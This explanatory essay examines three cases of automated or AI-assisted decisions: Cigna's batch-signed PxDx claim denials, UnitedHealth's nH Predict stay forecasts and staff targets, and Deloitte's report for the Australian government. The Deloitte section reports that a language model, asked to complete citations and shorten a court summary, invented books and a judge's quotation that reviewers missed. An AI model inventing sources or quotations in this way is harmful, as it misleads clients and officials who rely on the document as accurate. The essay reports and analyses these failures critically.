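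Ronald Hirsch, a physician who has worked as a medical-necessity reviewer, argues in ICD10monitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* that van Terheyden's case was a poor example. ProPublica didn't report which diagnosis code his doctor had submitted, so readers can't tell whether Cigna's published policy covered the test. The outside reviewer also relied on the fact that the test had confirmed a deficiency, when coverage should depend on what the doctor knew beforehand. Hirsch adds that the denial didn't affect van Terheyden's treatment, and that the value of vitamin D testing is controversial. He still has little doubt that Cigna, like other insurers, denies claims it should pay.

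His criticism weakens the case as evidence of a wrong denial, but it doesn't affect the figures on batch sign-off. The missing code also points to a weakness in PxDx, because a reviewer who saw only the codes would not notice if the doctor's office had entered a vague or mistaken one, while a reviewer with the medical record might. Cigna's reason for upholding the denial was weak too, since a patient can hardly document a deficiency before being tested for it.

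### Debby Day's account

Debby Day, a Cigna medical director from 2005 to 2022, described pressure to decide quickly on cases of a different kind from PxDx claims. Nurses prepared her files and recommended a decision, often on requests for approval before treatment. Her account is therefore about deference to colleagues and doesn't show how doctors handled PxDx claims.

Day told Rucker and Armstrong that some doctors pasted in the nurse's denial wording and moved on. She and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close". Day checked the files herself and found serious mistakes. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's in a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip. In a third case, Cigna had refused a test for a patient who supposedly had a sexually transmitted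 disease but actually had toenail fungus.

Cigna's spreadsheet listed a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for a prior authorisation. Cigna described this as the average time its doctors took, while Day and others understood it as a maximum. The reporters worked out that a doctor's productivity score was the total handle time of the cases she cleared, divided by the hours she worked. Their formula exactly reproduced 87% of the scores and came within two percentage points of all but one of the rest.

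A doctor working eight hours on cases allotted four minutes each had to clear 120 of them to score 100%. At ten minutes per case, the same doctor would have scored 40%. In October 2020, managers put Day on an improvement plan that required at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. She asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but said nobody would tell her. After a long period of stress and depression, she retired in 2022.

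Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said that it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, and that it had never heard of "click and close" and would not tolerate it. It called the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Cigna said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, and later added that managers might use the productivity figure to discuss a doctor who was far out of line with her peers. It also said that denying a case takes longer than approving it, so a rushed doctor would have no reason to favour denials. Day and another former director said denials were faster because the nurses supplied ready-made wording for them.

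Cigna also said it did not tie doctors' pay to denials or handle times. But in a 2019 email, Day's boss listed transaction volume among the factors in merit raises, bonuses and stock awards. Emails and a recorded call with her supervisor support Day's claim that her managers pressed her to work faster. The evidence that her colleagues signed without thinking is weaker, because it is mainly what she and other former directors remember.

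### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and another Cigna member sued the company in a California federal court in July 2023. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) listed six plaintiffs. They alleged that their policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director", but that PxDx made them instead. Cigna replied that a medical director did decide, because its doctors used PxDx.

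Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the policy wording could not let an algorithm decide, even if "a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. Because a judge has to take the factual allegations as true at this stage, Drozd decided what Cigna's policies would require under those facts without ruling on whether the allegations were accurate.

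Cigna won several points in the same ruling. A company medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had sent no such letters to Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs. The three plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, so Drozd found that PxDx had not handled their claims. Cigna had told Healthcare Finance News in 2023 that it could not confirm that PxDx had affected the original plaintiffs. Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the policy terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed them to amend the complaint, but they chose not to.

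The remaining part of the case concerns how Cigna handles claims. The plaintiffs accuse Cigna of breaching its duties under federal law as administrator of employers' health plans, and they also sue under California's unfair competition law. They want the court to stop the practice and make Cigna give up the gains it made from it.

The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, lists only two remaining named plaintiffs. Samantha Dababneh's claim concerns a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch's concerns spinal injections in 2016 and 2017. Rentsch alleges that his first denial letter mentioned PxDx, but Cigna denies sending that letter. By August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone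 whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers have agreed that each Cigna witness will testify only once for both cases.

There is less public information about the official inquiries. In May 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Cigna about a high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions. She suggested that policyholders were paying for care that Cigna should have covered, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so that rate doesn't measure how often PxDx is wrong overall. In July 2023 California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with other states. By April 2024, Rucker and Armstrong reported, Cigna had given the committee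 some details and McMorris Rodgers was still monitoring the matter. The US Department of Labor was still examining such practices.

### Does a fixed rule need a doctor?

Software compares two codes faster and more consistently than a doctor, and a doctor who repeats the comparison will agree with the software nearly every time, so this step doesn't need a doctor. The medical judgement comes earlier, when somebody decides which diagnoses justify a test. Cigna says its coverage policies draw on peer-reviewed research, and a good policy applied uniformly may well be fairer than dozens of doctors using their own standards.

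A doctor can help when the rule doesn't suit the patient or the clinic has entered the wrong code. To notice either problem, the doctor needs information the software didn't use, usually the medical record. Without the record, spending five minutes on the codes and the coverage policy would achieve little more than spending 1.2 seconds.

Cigna could have its doctors open the records for a random sample of denials. Reviewing one in a hundred of the 300,000 would take 250 hours, at five minutes each. Cigna would then know roughly how often the rule wrongly denies claims, and for which tests, and could correct the list. This wouldn't satisfy a law or policy that requires a doctor to decide every case, but it would probably catch more errors than signing every denial unread.

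Hirsch sees nothing odd in a medical director signing denials without reviewing each one. He writes that he never assumed the chief executive had personally checked his paycheck, and that a medical director who helped write the coverage policy could reasonably sign denials made under it. On this view, the director's signature means that he stands behind the policy. That would be sensible if the insurer explained it to patients, but a policy that promises a medical director's decision suggests that a doctor has considered the individual case. Employees can also check their pay against their contract, whereas most patients can't tell whether a test was medically necessary.

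If the doctor makes no judgement, the signature mainly helps the company to argue that a doctor made the decision. It also gives the patient the name of a doctor, but that doctor can explain little beyond the mismatch between the codes. Those who wrote the list and those who decided that nobody would open the file could explain the denial. According to the Clarkson Law Firm complaint, Dababneh's letter didn't name a doctor and was signed "Cigna Healthcare".

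## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: a forecast and the staff targets tied to it

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care while she is still in a hospital or nursing home, whereas Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches after patients had had their tests. Its maker, naviHealth, manages patients' care after they leave the hospital for Medicare Advantage insurers, the private companies that cover older and disabled Americans in place of the government's traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. Former employees say managers expected them to hold patients' stays to the forecast, but UnitedHealth says the forecast is only a guide.

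The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer gains when a member uses less care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost of a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 at about $14,650 at traditional Medicare's prices, compared with about $1,907 for thirty days of home care visits.

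### What the tool predicts

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described nH Predict in March 2023, in the first story on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The tool uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then produces a six-page report on the patient's mobility and mental capacity, likely care needs, expected length of stay and target discharge date.

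Suppose that 1,000 similar women with a broken shoulder stayed in a nursing home for between 6 and 45 days, and 17 on average. The average is a sensible starting point for planning, but it doesn't show whether this particular woman can dress herself on day 17. It may also be a poor measure of what patients need. Past stays depended partly on what insurers would pay for and partly on the nursing homes, which, Ross and Herman note, profited for decades from keeping patients as long as possible.

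naviHealth had published no study of how well the tool performs. Comparing its forecasts with actual stays wouldn't be a fair test if staff were trying to match them. When an insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient goes home, the forecast looks accurate whether or not she had recovered.

### From forecast to denial

A naviHealth care coordinator, or case manager, follows each patient. According to an internal presentation from January 2022, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, the coordinator runs nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital to determine where she should go next. Once she is in a nursing home, the forecast gives the coordinator a discharge date to work towards. A medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. If he decides she doesn't, she gets a notice that payment will stop. The doctors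 and therapists who treat her can recommend a longer stay, but they can't make the insurer pay for it.

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, went through each of these steps in 2019. nH Predict forecast that she would need 16.6 days of care. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth's staff repeatedly referred to the forecast when assessing her. Two days before the denial, a medical director cited it to argue that she had recovered enough. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she was in severe pain and couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. In the meantime, she had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

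Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, and UnitedHealth didn't yet own naviHealth. Her case is evidence that a doctor used the forecast as a reason for a denial, but it doesn't show how UnitedHealth later ran the system.

Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict forecast a 15-day nursing home stay. A couple of days after the forecast date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, she learned that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying, though staff were still moving her with a lifting harness. She lost two appeals before winning in front of a federal judge. By then, the nursing home had billed her for almost $40,000. UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss her case, citing privacy rules.

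Eight patients or their representatives are now suing UnitedHealth. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) lists five stages of appeal: the insurer, an independent review organisation, the same organisation again, an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. Winning an early appeal may not help for long. One of the patients, Frank Perry, received a notice on 10 May 2023, and a reviewer overturned it three days later. He received another on 15 May and lost both of his appeals against it. The draft answer attached to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) gives the same dates.

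### Staying within 1%

STAT reported in November 2023, based on internal documents, that naviHealth's target for that year was to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. Former employees said they risked discipline, and possibly dismissal, if they missed it. The plaintiffs make the same allegation in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, but they cite STAT, so the complaint isn't independent evidence. In their draft answer, UnitedHealth's lawyers deny both the target and the discipline.

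For a 20-day forecast, 1% is 4.8 hours. If the target applied to each case, a coordinator would have almost no discretion, because one extra day would be five times the permitted deviation.

The target more likely applied to an average. In their entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the STAT reporters call it an "overall target". Former employees spoke of missing it for the patients they oversaw, which suggests that managers calculated a figure for each coordinator's caseload. Neither description includes the formula.

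If the target applied to an average, a coordinator could choose which patients got extra days, but she could hardly increase the total. If she has 50 patients with 20-day forecasts, the forecasts add up to 1,000 days, and she can go over by 10. She could give all 10 to one patient who is recovering slowly, but to give another patient 10 more, she would have to send others home a total of 10 days early.

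The number of patients in the average also matters. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but the time patients need varies around them with a standard deviation of eight days. A coordinator who lets each of her 50 patients stay exactly as long as necessary will finish within 1% of the forecast total only about one time in seven. Even if managers count only overruns, she will miss the target about 43% of the time. Over 6,000 patients, the differences largely cancel out, so the company would nearly always meet the target. A 1% target could therefore be a reasonable check on the forecasts across a large company, but for one employee it mostly measures luck, unless she shortens stays to meet it.

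Coordinators could ask for exceptions. But STAT (2023) reported that in 2021, employees complained that their superiors were refusing to let them bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections. If that account is right, these employees could not override the algorithm without approval from above.

UnitedHealth could also change how much discretion its staff had. A separate set of its rules restricted rehabilitation care for some seriously ill patients. In early November 2023, managers abruptly told reviewers to stop following those rules and use more of their own judgement, according to an employee and internal documents cited in another STAT story (2023). At the time, federal officials were about to start auditing Medicare Advantage denials.

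### A guide or a decision?

In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *Minnesota judge*, UnitedHealth said that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that nH Predict helps staff and families plan a patient's recovery. naviHealth calls nH Predict "a care-support tool" and says in its *Patient Resources* that coordinators combine the tool's assessment with their years of clinical experience.

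A doctor may well make every denial and so have formal authority. The forecast can still have real authority if it influences which cases reach the doctor, when they reach him and what he reads in the file. A coordinator with a 1% target has a reason to question a patient's stay around the predicted date, even if she would otherwise have waited another week, so the forecast helps select the cases the doctor decides.

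The target is therefore central to the dispute. If managers judged individual employees by how closely they kept to the forecast, the forecast was much more than a guide. If the 1% was only a company-wide statistic, or if UnitedHealth is right to deny the allegation altogether, the company's description of the forecast as a guide is plausible. In February 2024, Medicare officials told insurers that software may help predict a length of stay, but that the coverage decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances.

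### Denial rates at three insurers

The Senate report covers the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Aides to the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, wrote it as a majority staff report, so it is not a finding by the full subcommittee. The denial rates come from the companies' own data and cover first decisions on requests to admit a patient to a facility, before any appeal.

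| Insurer and year | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Long-term acute care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| UnitedHealthcare 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| UnitedHealthcare 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| Humana 2019 | 7.1% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| Humana 2020 | 4.5% | 42.3% | 39.9% |
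| Humana 2021 | 4.9% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Humana 2022 | 6.3% | 51.3% | 61.4% |
| CVS 2019 | 18.8% | 39.3% | 61.7% |
| CVS 2020 | 19.0% | 37.9% | 66.0% |
| CVS 2021 | 18.0% | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| CVS 2022 | 19.7% | 48.1% | 72.5% |

Across all three kinds of facility, UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests in 2019 (roughly 22,000) and 22.7% in 2022 (roughly 74,500). Its denial rate for all care combined rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Regulators received only the combined figure, so they could not have seen the increase at these facilities.

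These figures don't measure how often UnitedHealthcare ended a stay early, where the length-of-stay forecast and the 1% target would matter most. They are also weak evidence that nH Predict caused more refusals of admission. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities had already nearly tripled in 2020, before naviHealth took over these requests during 2021, though the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff stress that denials accelerated after the takeover. Humana had used naviHealth for some of this care since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities was lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide admissions, and that the 2022 presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

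An insurer doesn't need an algorithm to refuse more care. Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, and the staff found no evidence that software was behind the increase. In late 2021, Humana held two training sessions, each for more than 120 reviewers, that stressed the cost of these hospitals and included material for explaining denials. Part of the increase was a return to normal after the pandemic, since the 2022 rate was only 7% above the 2019 rate.

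Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* quotes all three companies objecting to the report. UnitedHealthcare said the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of this kind of care. CVS said many of the documents were outdated or drafts. Humana called the report partisan and full of errors.

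### Review time and savings

In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a tool that points doctors and nurses to evidence in a patient's file. In tests, the tool had cut the time to review a request by six to ten minutes. When members asked whether the software might introduce bias, they were told that the reviewer was responsible for verifying the evidence. Verification would catch a passage the tool had misread, but a reviewer who opens only the pages it suggests can still miss the one that supports the patient's request.

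The committee also considered a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. In tests, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes, they denied more because they found evidence against requests that the first review had missed. If so, the model made reviews more accurate. But staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cite no test of whether it also led reviewers to overlook evidence in the patient's favour. The committee tentatively approved the model in May 2021.

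In late 2022, another UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to identify the denials that patients were likely to appeal. The group said it aimed to avoid appeals by making the correct decision earlier. The Senate staff suspect that the group was more interested in denials likely to be appealed than in wrongful denials generally. A system built that way would not help patients who were too ill or confused to appeal.

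In October 2022, CVS estimated that automating as many as 174,000 first reviews of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 a review. It had saved $2.5 billion by denying 225,000 requests, or about $11,100 per denial. At Cigna, a doctor's review of a cheap test could cost more than the claim. But for expensive care after a hospital stay, even a slow and thorough review costs little compared with what a denial saves, so cost is a poor excuse for rushing it.

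CVS nevertheless planned to do more reviews with fewer people. For 2019, it projected that the division handling Medicare Advantage would receive 16% more requests for surgery and other procedures and have a clinical team of 220 instead of 242. Each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests, before subtracting any that the software approved on its own. CVS told the subcommittee that its automated tools could not issue final denials.

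In 2021, CVS also began using an AI product called Post-Acute Analytics to reduce spending on nursing facilities. It first expected to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, and within months raised the projection to $77.3 million. It ended the programme in 2023.

### The claimed 90% error rate

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure they base on appeals. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, they state "upon information and belief" (they believe it but don't yet have proof) that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal to the insurer or to a judge. They also say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies the 90% figure.

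Even if both numbers were right, we could infer very little from them about denials in general. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have examined the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to nearly 100%. The patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases or relatives with time to help, but the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and be the least able to appeal.

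The plaintiffs' footnote for the 0.2% figure cites a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cite better figures from KFF, a health policy research group. In 2022, Medicare Advantage patients appealed just under 10% of denied requests for advance approval, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. Taking these figures as 10% and 80%, at least 8% of denials were wrong if every reversal corrected a mistake. The share could be as high as 98% if all the denials that patients didn't appeal were also wrong.

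A reversal doesn't always prove that the denial was a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have sent new information. Insurers also have a reason to reverse denials early. Humana warned in its training material that losing an appeal decided by the outside reviewer lowers a plan's public star rating. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the insurer was right either, since Millam lost twice before she won.

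Federal inspectors avoided the selection problem by sampling denials instead of waiting for patients to complain. They found that 13% of the denied requests they examined from 2019 met Medicare's rules. The sample covered many insurers and kinds of care, so the 13% isn't an error rate for nH Predict either. Transfers to post-hospital care were among the requests insurers were most likely to deny wrongly, so the rate for those may be higher.

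To measure nH Predict's own errors, independent clinicians would have to examine a random sample of patients on their predicted discharge dates and judge whether each was ready to leave. The sample would need to include patients whose stays nobody challenged, because the forecast can be wrong for them too.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*

The families of two members who had died filed the lawsuit in a Minnesota federal court on 14 November 2023, the day STAT published its story on the 1% target. More plaintiffs joined in April 2024. One of them, Carol Clemens, had out-of-pocket costs of $16,768 by then, Hilton reported. The plaintiffs want to represent patients nationwide, but the court has not yet decided whether they can.

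On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the other two go ahead, which allege that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with members and breached the duty of good faith implied in them. Both depend on the allegation that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors, much as the case against Cigna depends on whether a medical director really made the decision. UnitedHealth had also argued that the patients had not completed their appeals.

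On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They include its policies on these claims since January 2017, everything that analyses or discusses nH Predict, and records of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also identify the coordinators and medical directors involved in denials for 300 patients.

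The order also covers the performance evaluations and pay records of coordinators and medical directors, which may be the most useful documents. They could show whether the 1% target existed in the form STAT described, whether managers applied it to individual cases or to averages, and whether doctors had a similar incentive. The judge refused the plaintiffs' requests for nH Predict's source code and for all employee disciplinary records. Without the disciplinary records, it will be harder to show how often employees lost their jobs for departing from the forecast.

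Later that month, the plaintiffs asked for the bids that UnitedHealth submits to Medicare each year, which include its expected costs per member. According to UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs' lawyers explained in April that the company may have overstated how much care its members would use, and so obtained rates that were too high. On 10 August, UnitedHealth asked the court for permission to add a defence called the filed rate doctrine, which bars private lawsuits that challenge prices a regulator has approved. The defence would defeat this theory of damages, but it wouldn't settle who decided to end a patient's care. The plaintiffs oppose the request.

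UnitedHealth Group's lawyers wrote in the filing that neither side had yet questioned a witness under oath. The plaintiffs' request to represent other patients was nearly six months away, and the trial was more than eighteen months away.

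## Deloitte's report for the Australian government: AI errors that passed review

Deloitte, one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, used AI for work that looked clerical, completing footnotes and shortening a court summary, in preparing a report for the Australian government. The published report cited books that don't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a judge. Deloitte said its staff had reviewed the AI's output. A government official had also gone through the footnotes, but the errors were discovered only when an academic read the published report.

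### From commission to refund

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a partly automated system that suspends welfare payments to people who don't meet requirements such as attending appointments. It issued nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first three months of 2025, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). On 23 December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check the system and its code against the law and government policy. Deloitte produced a Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a 237-page Final Report dated 4 July, which the department published that month.

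Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed a book to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of it, and the title sounded preposterous for someone in her field. *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story carried by Castanet, quotes him as saying he knew at once that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

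The Australian Financial Review sent its first questions on 22 August. Five days later, it asked about Deanna Amato's lawsuit against the government over "robodebt", an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. Deloitte's report attributed a quotation to "Justice Davis", citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name is Davies, and the orders contain neither those paragraphs nor the quotation. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released emails containing the newspaper's questions under freedom of information law.

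Deloitte removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). The corrected version went online on 3 October 2025. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations notes that it replaced this version on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", without specifying what was still wrong.

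Deloitte also repaid the last instalment of its fee. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, had asked for A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value, in a letter of 8 September that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released separately.

### Where the AI came in

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. The client had agreed to one use, in which a tool based on ChatGPT helped analyse the welfare system's code. The client licensed the tool and hosted it in its own cloud environment. It had consented to this use after assessing a proposal from Deloitte that covered the risks and how to reduce them.

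The errors came from two other uses of AI at the end of the project, which that agreement didn't cover. The team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house Deloitte system that runs on OpenAI's models, for what Deloitte called "publishing related tasks". They asked the AI to shorten a summary of the Amato case that the team had already prepared. They also gave it the full list of sources and the draft citations to complete and format according to a style guide.

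Completing a citation is riskier than formatting it because a language model has to supply missing details rather than rearrange existing ones, and it can supply a plausible title as easily as the right one. Deloitte's correction for the Crawford book fits this explanation. Deloitte said the real source was a chapter Crawford had written with two colleagues, from the same publisher and year as the invented book. If the draft contained only her name, the publisher and "2021", the AI could have invented the rest.

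Some of the other corrections are harder to explain this way. The report cited a nonexistent 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system. Deloitte replaced it with her 2014 article on the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, from a different journal, and added a second source by other authors. Either the AI changed the title, subject, journal and year of an article on the source list, or Deloitte found a substitute afterwards.

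The invented Crawford book appeared in six footnotes of the Final Report, each with its own page numbers. Deloitte's list of corrections gave no page numbers for its replacement, so a reader couldn't tell which passage supported which claim. Crawford's name was also on a second invented book. A department official who tried to identify the real source named her 2017 book on the Australian constitution, while Deloitte named a collection she co-edited in 2020. Without the team's notes, an outsider can't tell which book the team used, if either.

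Deloitte hasn't explained the invented quotation in as much detail. It might have been in the summary the team prepared, or the AI might have added it while shortening the text. If it was already in the summary, the team's own research was also at fault.

### Four chances to catch the errors

The person who entered the prompts could most easily have checked the citations. That person already had the source list and the draft citations, so comparing each finished citation with them would have taken seconds. Deloitte says everyone on the team had training in using generative AI, including the importance of checking its output against source materials. The released letters don't identify the person or give their rank or deadline.

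According to Deloitte's letter of 2 September, the team then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The errors the team found were a good reason to check every remaining citation, because they showed that the AI had done more than rearrange the text. Deloitte didn't say who did the review, how long it took or whether the reviewers opened any of the sources.

Even less is known about the partner responsible for the report, who had the authority to hold it back. If the partner approved the text before the AI completed the citations, they approved a different version from the one Deloitte delivered. If they saw the final version, the invented books would have looked like the real ones in the neighbouring footnotes. Deloitte has not publicly said which happened.

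Deloitte's two accounts of its review are hard to reconcile. In September, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with their training and the firm's policies. On 14 October, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Both statements could be true if the team checked the output but skipped a later stage, such as the partner's review. Alternatively, the first account may have been wrong.

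If Deloitte's staff followed the normal review process and still missed these errors, reports for other clients that went through the same process could have similar ones. If staff skipped part of the process, the process itself may be sound, but Deloitte needs to make it harder to skip.

The department, as the client, had the last chance to catch the errors. On Tuesday 1 July, an assistant director there proposed a timetable to Deloitte under which the department would comment by the end of Wednesday, and Deloitte would have a day for edits and formatting and deliver on Friday. She also listed twelve "initial formatting issues" with the footnotes and references. Nine were broken links, six of them caused by a stray space in the web address.

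Somebody had therefore clicked through the footnotes, but the invented books and articles had no links to check. The department had received a citation to one of those books even earlier, in the Statement of Assurance of 18 June. The official had little reason to suspect an invented source, because the department had paid for an independent expert review. Rishniw later wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance".

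She also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. Disclosure might have helped, because an official who knew that AI had completed the citations would have had a reason to look up the cited books as well as test the links.

Several rounds of review catch far fewer errors when every reviewer checks the same thing. If four reviewers each independently caught half the errors, about 6% would get through. But four reviewers who all checked only the layout would miss every invented book whose title was formatted correctly.

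### Easy to produce, slow to check

A team normally spends its review time on the findings, which usually makes sense because a person formatting a footnote is likely to do no worse than misplace a comma or get a year wrong. Reference-management software is even safer because it stores the author, title and date separately and only changes their order. A language model rewrites the whole citation, so a formatting request can change which book the report cites. A team that has already reviewed the content may not check the citation again.

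Complete citations also look trustworthy. Before generative AI, an author who gave a page range had usually opened the book or copied the reference from someone who had. A model can generate a page range without consulting a book. The false citations named real scholars, publishers and journals, so someone outside the field had no obvious reason to doubt them. Rudge could reject one on sight because he knew Crawford's work, but a consultant or civil servant would have had to search for it.

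Checking a citation to an invented book can take longer than checking one to a real book, because the reader may have to try the publisher, a library catalogue and the author's list of publications, and even then can't be quite sure the book doesn't exist. After the errors became public, the department compiled a table of the citations in both documents. For the Final Report, it marked more than 40 entries for review, about half because it couldn't find or confirm the source. Others had small mistakes, such as a misspelt name or an outdated year.

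This check also missed errors. The Final Report gave the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report on automated debts, and the department caught the mistake in three footnotes but marked the same number as accurate in two others. It also accepted citations that placed the same article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney in different journals in Deloitte's two documents. Deloitte produced its corrected version by checking manually without AI, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*, but the department still had to replace that version four months later.

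The Final Report had 141 footnotes. If it takes three minutes to confirm that a source exists, one person could have checked them all in about seven hours. Reading the cited pages to see whether they support the report's claims might take 15 minutes a footnote, or about 35 hours in total. The timetable left Deloitte one day for edits and formatting, which was enough time for one person to do the first check but not the second.

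At an assumed A$300 an hour, the seven-hour check would have cost about A$2,100, less than half a percent of the fee. It would have been worth doing if it had more than about a 2% chance of preventing the refund, even without counting the damage to Deloitte's reputation. Cost therefore poorly explains why the team skipped it. They may have thought the citations were finished.

It's unclear how much efficiency pressure contributed. Deloitte and the department had discussed using AI to make the review faster and better, and the firm planned to invest $3 billion in generative AI through the 2030 financial year (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). But the released correspondence contains no evidence that Deloitte had cut the team or given it too little time.

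### Did the false sources matter?

Deloitte maintains that the errors don't affect its findings or recommendations, and the department has kept both. Deloitte mainly analysed code and policy documents and interviewed the department's staff, and none of that work depends on the book attributed to Crawford. It also gave the client an unfavourable assessment. According to the Australian Greens, Deloitte reported "substantial issues" and could not assure the government that the system complied with the law.

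But the Statement of Assurance, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published as *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, also listed a review of academic literature among Deloitte's methods. The footnote to that item originally cited the invented Crawford book first. Rudge told the Associated Press that the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read. Deloitte's defence partly supports him, because if the findings stay the same whichever books the footnotes cite, the literature contributed little to them.

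The invented quotation is more serious. Deloitte's job was to compare the system with the law, and the Amato case concerned what evidence the government needs before it claims a debt. The quotation attributed a legal rule on this point to a judge. An official who relied on it would have misunderstood what the court wrote, even if the rule was correct.

Outsiders could find these errors because anyone can look up a book or a court order. They can't easily check the AI-assisted code analysis, which mattered much more to the findings. Nobody has reported errors in that analysis, and the department had approved and hosted the tool. Still, the public learned about the mistakes that were easiest to see, so the footnote errors are weak evidence about the quality of the rest of the report.

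### Who answered for it

Deloitte's first explanations were incomplete. On the afternoon of 22 August, it sent the department a draft press statement claiming that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that a few titles did not fully match their sources. That evening, it assured the department in a letter that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the newspaper's questions about the invented quotation showed that there was also an error in the text of the report.

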